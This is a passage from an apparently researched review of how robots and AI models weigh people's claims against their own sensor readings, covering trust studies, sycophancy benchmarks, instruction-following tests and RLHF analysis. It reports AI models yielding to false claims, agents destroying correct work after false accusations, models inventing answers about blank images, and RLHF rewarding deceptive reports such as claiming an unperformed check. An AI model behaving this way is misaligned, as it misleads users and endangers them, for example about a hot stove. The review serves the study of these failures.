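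The experiment by Hellou and colleagues with the swapped balls seems to show the opposite, since most of the people whom that robot rightly corrected did not accept the correction. The most likely reason for the difference is that those people had watched the balls go into the boxes, while the memory in the video belonged to a fictional user. People also expect a machine to get a schedule right. So the 2025 result may overstate how easily people would give up their own memories, particularly of things they had seen.

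### Rejecting a robot that is right

The same people can follow a robot's wrong advice and reject its correct advice. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had 140 people search a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot checked each building with a camera, a microphone and a chemical sensor, then called it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Even when the robot was always right, people went against its advice 8% of the time.

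The other version had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. It gave some people only its verdict, told others what each sensor had detected, and told a third group how confident it was, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment." A follow-up, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), gave 61 students at a military school a similar robot that was right 80% of the time, with and without stated confidence.

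Both papers report how often people followed the robot and how often they decided correctly. The robot was wrong about one time in six in the first study and one time in five in the second, so readers can also estimate from these two rates how often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Following right advice raises both rates, while following wrong advice raises only the rate of following the robot, and rejecting wrong advice raises only the rate of correct decisions.

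| Study and what the robot added to its verdict | Followed the robot | Decided correctly | Followed when it was wrong (derived) | Rejected when it was right (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, nothing | 74% | 72% | 57% | 22% |
| 2016, what its sensors detected | 82% | 87% | 34% | 9% |
| 2016, its confidence | 85% | 92% | 28% | 4% |
| 2018, nothing | 89% | 69% | about 100% | 14% |
| 2018, its confidence | 79% | 85% | 35% | 10% |

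In the 2018 study, people who received no explanations followed the robot 89% of the time. The robot was right only 80% of the time, so the paper says they overtrusted it. But they also rejected about one in seven of its correct verdicts. Following it exactly 80% of the time would not have shown that their trust was calibrated either, because they could still have accepted some wrong verdicts and rejected some correct ones.

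When the robot in the 2016 study gave its verdict without explanation, people were about twice as likely to object if it was wrong as if it was right. When it also stated its confidence, they were about 18 times as likely. But these people hadn't seen inside the buildings. When the camera missed a gunman, the other sensors sometimes conflicted with it and the robot's stated confidence fell, so many of the objections were probably just a response to the robot's own uncertainty. They led to better decisions about protective gear, but they gave the robot little evidence that it didn't already have.

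Stated confidence also had a drawback. In the 2018 study, people asked to name the robot's faulty parts scored 0.41 out of 1 if it had given only verdicts, but 0.28 if it had stated its confidence. The researchers suggest that people without explanations had to work out for themselves what was wrong. People who were told the robot's confidence were therefore less able to tell it something like "Your camera keeps missing people", which may be the most valuable claim anyone could make to such a robot.

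People's general opinions of a robot are less useful. In the same study, stated confidence raised average trust from 3.0 to 5.1 out of 7, even though people then followed the robot less often. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments of this kind, in which the robot's readings followed a fixed script. People whose own decisions had turned out better rated the same robot as more benevolent and honest. So "you're useless" may partly reflect how the speaker's own decisions have turned out. The robot should ask which reading was wrong before it discounts any of its sensors.

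Experts can still wrongly reject correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and people recruited online made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. In three of the formats tested, the tutors were more likely than the online recruits to be wrong when the AI was right. The difference wasn't significant when the AI explained its reasoning in ordinary text. A grandfather who has cooked on the same stove for thirty years may likewise be too quick to dismiss a robot's correct reading, and he may need to hear the reason for it.

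People's trust also depends on their recent experience. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked 80 people to rate their trust in an AI assistant after each question. Those with low trust were more likely to reject its next correct answer, and those with high trust were more likely to accept its next wrong one. A person who objects just after a robot makes a mistake may therefore be reacting partly to that mistake, although the mistake is also a reason for the robot to rely less on its own judgment.

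### How to disagree with a person

If a robot doubts that "the stove is off" but complies without saying so, the family will leave for the weekend without knowing that the plate looks hot, and will probably take the robot's silence as agreement. If it refuses without explaining why, the person learns that it disagrees but has no reason to respond to. The robot at the table edge gave its reason, so the person could respond by offering to catch it.

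The robot would do better to state its reading, how sure it is, and what would settle the matter. In the original stove conflict, it could say: "The plate looks hot, so I think there's a one-in-three chance the burner is on. It may just be cooling. Is the dial at zero?"

The reconnaissance studies support the first two parts. Sensor observations and stated confidence both helped people working with the faulty robot, and the 2016 study found no significant difference between them. They seem to help in different ways, though the study didn't test them together. Confidence helps a person decide whether to follow the robot, while an observation gives them something specific to correct. Stated confidence helps only if it is lower when the robot is wrong. If a robot with one camera misreads a reflection, saying it is "95% sure" will only make a truthful person more likely to back down.

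None of these experiments tested the third part, offering a way to settle the disagreement. The argument for it is that a person who saw the balls go into the box has little reason to defer to a robot that only says otherwise, but opening the box could show who is right without either having to trust the other's word.

The wording of a robot's message needs care, because a misleading reason can persuade people. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, 22% of people followed the robot when it only asked them to, and 25% when it added "because I am a robot". That 25% isn't significantly above the 12% who followed without any message, so the empty reason may have done nothing. When the robot said it knew the closest exit, 44% followed, a significant increase, even though both exits were equally far away. A designer who judged messages only by how many people complied would have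 chosen this misleading one. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

Robots that use language models may have the opposite fault and agree too easily. *Robotic Sycophancy* (2026), a scoping review (a survey of existing research on a topic), examined 23 historical and modern studies and collected ways to measure sycophancy in robots. It warns that a sycophantic robot could influence people's decisions and lead them to overtrust it. The review is preparation for experiments on this, so its warning is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding about robots in homes.

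Some evidence from AI without bodies suggests that false agreement does harm. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI models. When one model confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. In the same way, a robot that politely agreed that the stove was off could make its owner less likely to believe a neighbour who said it was on.

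*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associated one component of sycophancy, excitement, with positive qualities, but not another, obsequiousness. So a robot could perhaps be cheerful and still disagree with someone about the facts. The attentive robot dog suggests a limit, since its charm made up for bad searching. People may accept corrections more readily from a robot they like, but it will also mislead them more easily when its camera is wrong.

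If the person insists and it is safe to comply, the robot can do so without pretending to be convinced. It can say, "All right, I'll leave it, but the plate still looks hot," so that the next person who walks into the kitchen knows the plate may still be hot.

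## What current models do when words and images disagree

A robot can do as a person asks and still say that the plate looks hot only if its model retains what the camera shows after the person contradicts it. Current models often fail in two opposite ways. Models that answer or plan in words tend to yield to the user, even about things in plain view, while models that output movements often act as though the user had said something else or nothing.

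The scores below come from papers published in 2025 and 2026, and each applies only to the model versions named with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced several of those models, and newer models can behave quite differently.

### Talked out of a correct answer

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and scenes that invite racial stereotypes. They kept only the questions each model got right by itself, then asked them again with a wrong answer from the user. When the wrong answer accompanied the question, Gemini 3 Flash switched to it on 17% of those questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40%, GPT-5.4 Mini on 43% and Mistral Small 4 on 60%.

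The plainest wording, "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer, worked best. It succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% when the user claimed to be an expert and 24% when the user was "absolutely convinced". It also worked best as a reply to the model's own answer, when it could only have come from the user, so it probably didn't succeed just because models took it as information from whoever wrote the question. This is a problem for a home robot because claims like "the stove is off" are also plain statements.

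Islam and colleagues also looked for four signs that the user's belief had bent the model's written reasoning:

1. The model describes the picture differently, in the direction of the user's claim, although the picture isn't ambiguous.
2. It treats the claim as a reason to change its mind, instead of checking the claim against the picture.
3. It works out the right answer from the picture, then switches to the user's answer without citing anything new in the picture.
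4. It acknowledges the right answer, then constructs another interpretation of the picture that makes the user right.

The first sign, a changed description of the image, would probably do the most damage in a robot. In the original stove conflict, the person said "off", the camera read "hot", and the robot was left 67% sure that the stove was off. If the claim also changes the software's description of the plate from "hot" to "not hot", the robot counts the person's word twice, once as a claim and once as a reading. With the earlier percentages, a "not hot" reading favours "off" by a factor of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the robot would become 99.7% sure that the stove is off. On the clock questions, the bending nearly always began with a changed description of the clock face, although human annotators agreed only moderately about where bent reasoning started.

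The second sign is more doubtful, since a person's claim often is a reason to change one's mind.

The researchers tested whether the distorted reasoning caused the wrong answers. They took questions on which a model had yielded to all five forms of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced earlier. They left the picture and the user's claim in place and had the model write only the answer. This restored the right answer in 79% of the mathematical cases but only 31% of the pathology cases. A robot could try something similar by recording its sensor reading before it processes what the person said. The pathology result suggests that this would help less with quick visual judgements, which make up most of a home robot's decisions.

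### Planning around things that aren't there

A model that plans for a robot can go along with a mistaken instruction without saying it agrees. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a test built from 1,250 images in robotics datasets. Its 6,069 instructions should all make the planner stop or ask a question. One is a request for a rubber duck when there is none in the picture, and another is to turn off a monitor that is already off.

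Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six models, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which is designed to plan robot actions, abstained on 16.5%. Across all six, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. Extra reasoning made the GPT-5.4 family abstain less often. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions.

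The prompt accounts for much of this. When the researchers told the planner that it could abstain and gave it an example for each kind of problem, the rate for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini went from 15.4% to 88.6%. Apparently the models could recognise many of these problems but didn't treat stopping as an option. However, a planner that refused everything would score 100%, and the paper gives no matching score for instructions that the planner should carry out, so a buyer can't tell from the 93.6% whether the robot would still fetch a cup that is there.

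Some of the failures also look sensible. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to search for an object that wasn't in view, which the test counts as a failure to abstain. Liu and Yang's robot moved its camera three times and found the tablets it had first missed, and the test would presumably count that search as a failure too.

Software agents can act on a person's false claim as well as agree with it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 models finished, correct work and then falsely blamed that work for a later fault. The agents couldn't check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. One agent recognised that deleting a certificate would disable a website's secure connections, and deleted it anyway. The worst model, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. These agents edit files rather than move objects,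 but a robot can also face a claim that it has some reason to doubt and no way to check. Agents did less damage when the work came with saved evidence than when they had only just finished it, which is a reason to let a robot record why it thinks the stove is on.

### Answering about a black picture

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, use "visual sycophancy" for something different. They replace the picture with a black rectangle, ask the usual question without pressuring the model, and check whether it answers as if it could see the picture.

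They call the result visual sycophancy if it meets three conditions. Sentences such as "The image is completely black" must become more probable to the model, so that the missing picture has registered. The probabilities behind its answer must change, so that the picture mattered. And the model must still give an answer. Nine open models with 1,000 questions each did this in 28.1% of cases and refused in 47.8%. In most of the rest, removing the picture hardly changed the probabilities behind the answer. (Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%, because they counted many refusals as answers.)

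| Model | Registered the black picture but answered anyway | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 0.9% | 98.0% |

In both Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger model made up answers more often. The next Qwen generation almost never did, although accuracy on normal pictures rose by only about three percentage points from the older 7B model to the newer 8B one. Hong and Quan suspect a change in the later stages of training but can't separate its effect from other differences between the generations. Either way, a high score for one generation is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

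The black picture is relevant to robots because a camera lens can get covered. Given a black picture, Pixtral-12B made up an answer in 72% of cases. A robot using that model could invent a reading of the stove and then weigh it against what someone standing there says. The robot should defer to the person in that case, so a test that rewards models for sticking to their answers would reward the wrong behaviour.

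### Movements that hardly depend on the words

VLAs, which output movements directly, have the opposite problem. Many of them succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, and show how the models perform when the two differ more.

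One task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the instruction was just "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements. When the bottle was missing, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood, and when alphabet soup was there instead, it picked up the soup. These examples don't show how often such errors happen, but success rates were measured for moved objects. Two models from 2024, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place.

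These arms were following their training, not relying on their cameras over the person's words, since they reached for a bottle where neither the words nor the picture indicated one. False claims don't mislead a robot like this, but only because it ignores true claims as well.

Those examples don't show whether an arm that fails at a nonsensical task stopped because of the problem or tried and fumbled. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) separates the two cases by pairing each faulty instruction with a valid one from the same starting position. Its 1,413 faulty instructions contradict themselves, refer to missing objects, rely on a false spatial relation or require something physically impossible.

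All eight VLAs completed the original task less often when the instruction was faulty. The drop ranged from 17 percentage points for π0.5, which still completed it 77% of the time, to 56 points for OpenVLA. When the instruction named something that wasn't there, the arms still completed the original task in 64% of runs on average.

The runs that failed don't look much like refusals either. Hou and colleagues looked at pairs of runs in which the arm succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the faulty one. In the failed runs, the arms still moved on average 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as in the successful ones, depending on the model. The first 20 movements were also similar, partly because both runs start from the same place. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". A table of success rates would hide it, so a designer could mistake failed attempts for caution.

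Telling these models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. With such a prompt, π0-FAST completed 21 percentage points fewer of the faulty tasks, but also 39 points fewer of the valid ones. A side effect like this couldn't show up in RoboAbstention's figures.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether a robot arm uses the content of the advice it is given. They collected 684 failed attempts by five VLAs and had a VLM watch each one and write a correction, such as where to move the gripper. They then repeated each attempt with the correction, with the opposite advice, and with no advice but a new random seed. A model that uses the content of the advice should do best with the correction and worst with its opposite.

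Across all five models, the arms succeeded in 10% of attempts with the correction, 8% with the inverted correction and 21% with neither. The runs with either correction may have done worse partly because they reused the random seed that had just led to failure. The comparison between the true and inverted corrections doesn't have this problem, and no model showed a significant difference between them. The arms moved in the direction the correction specified about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Retraining on instructions that described each part of a movement raised this to 84%, so such models can learn to follow corrections.

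One further test comes closest to the subject of spoken claims. A transparent barrier stands on one side of a carrot. The camera can't see it, as with a glass door, but the instruction correctly says that it is there and which side to approach from. In every successful run, including those with retrained models, the gripper passed over the barrier.

### What these tests measure

Most of these tests don't involve a spoken claim. The instruction "Turn off the monitor" presupposes that the monitor is on, and if it is already off, a planner can say so. The claim "The monitor is on" gives the robot a reason to believe that it is, and the speaker may have just pressed the button. A planner could learn to catch every false presupposition in RoboAbstention and still believe anyone who says the stove is off.

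| Test | What the model hears | Are there matching cases in which the person is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | A wrong answer about a picture | No |
| Yeke and colleagues | An instruction it shouldn't carry out | No |
| Mao and colleagues | A false accusation about finished work | No |
| Hong and Quan | A question about a black picture | The person makes no claim |
| Zhou and colleagues | An ordinary or meaningless instruction | Yes, the original tasks |
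| Hou and colleagues | An instruction with a false premise | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | A correction or its opposite | Yes |

Leaving out true claims matters most in tests of whether a model yields to what a person says. If every claim is false, a model that always ignores people would get a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in their simulated household by pairing every true claim with a false one.

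The pathology questions, which produced the most yielding of any subject, show that a one-sided test can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up 72% of its correct answers when the user's claim came with the question, and 95.5% when the user contradicted it afterwards. But these were yes-or-no questions, and it had answered only 94 of 150 correctly, when random guessing would get about 75. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 38 and guessed another 56 correctly. More than half of the correct answers it gave up may therefore have been lucky guesses.

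Suppose a model is right 63% of the time on such questions, the person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person is right in

(0.37 × 0.80) / (0.37 × 0.80 + 0.63 × 0.20) ≈ 70%

of cases. The model should therefore side with the person whenever they disagree. But the test keeps only the disagreements in which the model was right at first, so this sensible policy would count as sycophantic every time.

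Even so, the models had no information about how reliable the user was, and a plain assertion swayed them more than a claim of expertise did, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence. Gemini 3 Flash answered 99 of the same 150 questions correctly and abandoned only 26% of those answers when the claim came with the question. Still, the percentage of answers a model abandons doesn't by itself show how many of them it was wrong to abandon.

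### Updating or caving in

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By this standard, a robot can reasonably believe a careful witness who turns out to be wrong. But it is being sycophantic if it drops a clear reading that the stove is on because someone in another room said "I think it's off", even if the stove is off.

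One study tested how a source's credibility affects models' answers, using written multiple-choice questions without pictures. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, all newer than the models Islam and colleagues used. In one experiment, the same wrong answer came from the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed more credible sources more often, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answers more often switched to the source's.

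This looks more like weighing evidence badly than like flattery. A second experiment supports that reading, because the user's false belief shifted the models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see them as when the user would. The user did have some extra influence, since an unsupported claim shifted the answers more when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance. But assuring a robot that its owner won't mind being contradicted probably wouldn't make it much more likely to stand by its sensor readings.

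A third experiment included questions that the models had got wrong, and either the user or a credible source then gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 therefore rejected most of the correct answers and distinguished less between the two sources, although it would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone. Prompts against sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept answers from reliable sources, as well as from the user.

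The two tendencies also seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers made the models yield less to users, but also made them accept fewer true corrections from credible sources. Their general abilities stayed about the same.

A test should measure whether a model defers more when it has more reason to. None of these experiments paired a picture with a speaker whose view of the scene varied, but the stove example could be adapted to do so. A tester could show the model a thermal image of a hot plate while a person says "it's off", sometimes from beside the stove and sometimes from another room. The person should be right in half of the trials from each location. Using the earlier percentages, the model should put the probability of "off" at about 67% when the person is at the stove and 30% when they are in another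 room. A model that always defers to the person will answer "off" in both cases. One that ignores people will answer "on" in both, and would score highest if the test included only false claims.

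## How to train and audit a policy of deference

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't directly teach a robot to give more weight to a person at the stove than to a person in another room. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model flattered users to the point of being unreliable.

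### Why approval teaches agreement

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, reduce the problem to two actions. Suppose someone says the stove is off when it is on. The robot can agree or correct them, and a rater then approves or doesn't. The robot has to learn what raters like, but its picture of them is too simple. It assumes that if they approve of agreement with probability θ, they approve of correction with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a rater who likes both. If π is the share of cases in which the robot currently agrees, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

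θ = π × p(agree) + (1 − π) × (1 − p(correct))

where p(agree) and p(correct) are the true rates of approval. The robot agrees whenever θ is above one half.

Suppose raters approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 70% of the time. A robot that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, while one that always corrects arrives at θ = 0.3 and keeps correcting. A robot that starts out agreeing more than two thirds of the time stays agreeable, even though raters prefer correction. In this model, correction is the only stable outcome if raters approve of it more than half the time and approve of agreement less than half the time. If they approve of both less than half the time, the robot switches back and forth.

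The threshold of one half comes from assuming that the two approval rates add up to one. Real reward models score each answer separately, so the number shouldn't be taken literally. The threshold model also covers only false claims, so it understates the problem in a home. When the person is right, agreeing is the honest answer. A robot whose owner is usually right will therefore earn a lot of deserved approval for agreeing, and may not learn to disagree when the owner is wrong.

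Raters who can't see the sensor data add to the problem. They read that a person in the kitchen said the stove was off and that the robot objected, and the person seems more likely to know. Suppose the claim is false, and raters who see the thermal image approve of correcting it 80% of the time and of accepting it 30% of the time, while raters who see only the words approve 45% and 60% of the time, respectively. If every rater sees the image, training can settle only on honesty. If one in five sees it, average approval is 52% for correcting the person and 54% for agreeing, so even a robot that predicts its raters' approval perfectly would learn to agree.

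When raters observe only part of what happened, RLHF rewards whatever looks best to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that a policy which maximises how good its behaviour looks to them has at least one of two faults. It makes things look better than they are, or it goes to needless trouble to look good. A kitchen robot with the first fault might report having checked a dial that it never looked at. One with the second might drive to the stove after every remark because raters like to see it checking. Showing raters the image and the later outcome would remove much of the incentive for both.

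A small preference for agreement shifts a model less if the model was surer to begin with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a false claim. If the factor is 7.4, a model that used to agree 20% of the time will agree 65% of the time, but one that used to agree 1% of the time will agree only 7% of the time. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. Applying the same penalty to true claims would train the robot to distrust people.

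Approval is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models were trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences. After the imitation stage, their scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Later stages still matter in some models. OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% of the time at release, after a further stage that rewarded checkable answers. Approval might also have influenced the imitation stage, if models trained on approval wrote some of the example answers.

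*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that most tests combine. Models that have only learned to predict text already shift towards a claim in the question, and they shift further when the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objects mostly appears later, in every model that has had further training. When the objection names another answer, most of these models give up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. A robot should shift towards a claim according to how reliable the speaker is, since a professor's word is better evidence, but it should not drop an answer just because someone objects.

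### Stubbornness as a side effect

The obvious remedy is to train the model to resist false claims, but this training should not teach it to ignore claims that are evidence. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers recorded a model's answer to a question, added a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trained the model to respond as it had before. That makes sense for "I like answer A", which is no evidence for A, but it would be a mistake for "I've just turned the stove off", which should change the model's answer.

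Training only on true claims fails in the opposite way. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes examples in which users give the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. A model trained on these examples also confirms wrong answers, because checking and agreeing produce the same response when the user is always right.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, measured how training a model to resist users' false claims affects its response to true ones. They asked Qwen2-VL-7B questions about images and then added a hesitant opinion from the user or a bare objection. The original model gave up 13.00% of its correct answers when the user was wrong, and corrected 34.39% of its wrong answers when the user was right. After ordinary fine-tuning on misleading claims, it gave up only 0.55% of its correct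 answers, but it also corrected only 6.18% of its wrong ones.

The paper's own method trains the model to describe the image in words, consider whether the user is misleading or correcting it, and then answer. The trained model gave up 3.47% of its correct answers and accepted 28.86% of corrections. Without the middle step, it accepted only 10.22% of corrections. The extra text raised the time per question from about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, a delay that hardly matters when the question is about a stove. Prompting the untrained model to follow the same steps made it change its answer more readily in either direction, and it gave up 35.10% of its correct answers and accepted 60.04% of corrections.

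The best version depends on how often people are right when they disagree with the robot. The table shows how many correct answers each version would gain or lose per 100 disagreements, calculated from Pi and colleagues' rates.

| Version | Person right in 20% | Person right in 50% | Person right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −3.5 | +10.7 | +24.9 |
| Fine-tuned to resist | +0.8 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
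| Trained to reflect | +3.0 | +12.7 | +22.4 |
| Prompted to reflect, untrained | −16.1 | +12.5 | +41.0 |

If people are right in 80% of disagreements, the most sycophantic version performs far better than the others. A manufacturer that lowered the sycophancy rate without first measuring how often its customers are right could easily make the robot worse. The model is from 2024, so its rates are out of date, but the same calculation works for any model with both rates measured.

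Training data should pair every false claim with a true one, as Cheng and colleagues did in their household tests. The pairing also has to hold within each kind of claim. If confident claims were mostly false in training, the robot would learn to distrust confidence instead of checking the claim against its sensor readings.

Training on equal numbers of true and false claims also teaches the robot, falsely, that people are wrong half the time. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a memory experiment in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven attempts. If this rate holds in the home, the odds that a claim about an object's location is true start at 6 to 1, not 1 to 1. A designer can correct for this by multiplying the trained robot's odds by six, so that a claim the robot rates as 50% likely counts as 86% likely.

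### Reward for what happens afterwards

Designers can reward the robot for how things turned out rather than for whether the person liked its answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. Ordinary RLHF trained it to tell a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell, until customers would have done better to buy nothing. In their method, a second model simulates what happens after the purchase, and only then is the rating given. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the assistant said that none of the televisions had 8K.

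A language model stood in for the raters during training, though a study with human participants also favoured the new method. The simulated outcomes can be imperfect because their errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making things sound better than they are.

For a robot, the outcome could be whether the burner was actually off, regardless of what its owner thought at the time. But a single outcome can reward a bad decision. Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true and wrongly accepting it does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The robot should not accept it, yet accepting it would work out well four times in five. Training will teach the robot this only if false claims occur often enough and the penalty for accepting them reflects the full harm. Real fires are too dangerous to use for training, so these cases have to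 come from simulations like HomeLoop. An independent check also has to determine the outcome, as it does when the robot scores a speaker's record.

### Reading the image before hearing the claim

One way to stop a claim from changing how a model describes an image is to hide the claim from the model. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models whether images showed something morally wrong, then disagreed with each answer without giving a reason. In their claim-blind method, when the user disagrees, the software deletes the conversation and judges the image five more times. It adopts the majority verdict if the majority is large enough, and otherwise keeps the first answer. They compared this method with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step from what it could see. The figures are the percentages of answers that changed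 after the user disagreed.

| Model | Images | No remedy | Reasoning prompt | Claim-blind vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Real | 27.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Real | 6.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Real | 65.6 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Synthetic | 15.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Synthetic | 6.7 | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Synthetic | 61.0 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The claim-blind vote helped in all six cases, while the prompt made the 8B model worse on synthetic images. But the vote discards everything the user said. That does no harm in these tests, where the user gives no reason, but if a user said "he isn't pushing her, he's catching her", the software would delete the explanation along with the pressure. The measure can't reveal this loss, because it also counts a change to the right answer as sycophancy. Five looks at the same image are also far from independent.

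For models without any remedy, Rabby and colleagues measured how often disagreement turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it turned a wrong answer into a right one. On real images, InternVL3.5-38B changed 61% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 72% of its wrong answers, so it usually switched its answer whether or not the answer was right. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed few of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected almost none of their wrong answers.

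A robot can keep the useful part of the claim-blind method by interpreting the thermal image before the language model processes what the person said. It should store that reading and then combine it with the claim using Bayes' rule. In the original stove conflict, this gives a 67% probability that the stove is off. Letting the claim alter the reading would give 99.7%, and leaving out the claim would give about 10%.

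### Teaching a robot to doubt an instruction

A VLA has to learn to use what people say before it can learn when to discount it. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions had a 44.6% success rate across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them. The scenes were so predictable that the image alone usually revealed the task. Training data would have to pair the same scene with different instructions, so that the model needs the instruction to identify the task.

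Hou and colleagues describe work by Hsieh and colleagues (2025), who trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to detect a false premise and offer a clarification or correction before it moves. If someone asks for a bottle that isn't there and the robot sees a can of soup, it could then mention the soup instead of silently picking it up. An explicit reply also lets an auditor tell whether the robot refused or fumbled, which is hard to judge from the arm's movements.

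Learning to reject false claims may not teach a robot to recognize a faulty camera. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples, half of them with false premises about a valid image. When the image was invalid, the fine-tuned model answered as if it could see in 74% of cases, up from 45% before the training. Training aimed at invalid images reduced this to 6%, but some versions of it also made the model decline a fifth of valid images. A robot therefore needs training examples with false claims, with invalid images, and with neither.

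Once a robot can answer "not found", it may do so too early. Su and colleagues built pairs of instructions for simulated houses. The two instructions in each pair send the robot from the same starting point to the same room, but one names an object that is there and the other an object that isn't. They added a "not found" answer to DUET, a navigation model trained on example routes. The model tended to give that answer before it had searched the room properly, and on average it observed only 69.5% of the objects there.

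Seeing 69.5% of a room's objects without finding the one a person said was there is too little evidence to contradict that person. Suppose people are right six times in seven about where an object is, and the robot would recognise the object if it came into view. After that search, the odds that the object is there are 6 × 0.305 = 1.83 to 1, or a probability of 65%, so the robot should still believe the person. It would have to see about 98% of the objects before the probability fell to 10%. If the robot had learned from the benchmark's equal mix of true and false instructions, it would put the probability at 23% after the same search.

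The paper's main score discourages giving up early. A robot earns points only if it reaches the right room and gives the right answer. It then loses points in proportion to how much of the room it missed, and loses more if its search was much shorter or longer than a reference route. A robot that searches half or twice the reference distance loses at least half its points.

Su and colleagues' system, ROAM, uses one model to reach the room and another to search it. It saw 82% of the objects. It reached the right room and gave the right answer in 37.6% of runs, compared with 33.8% for DUET. Most of this gain came from finding the room more often. Once in the right room, ROAM answered correctly about 64% of the time and DUET about 63%. Giving the same answer every time would score around 50%.

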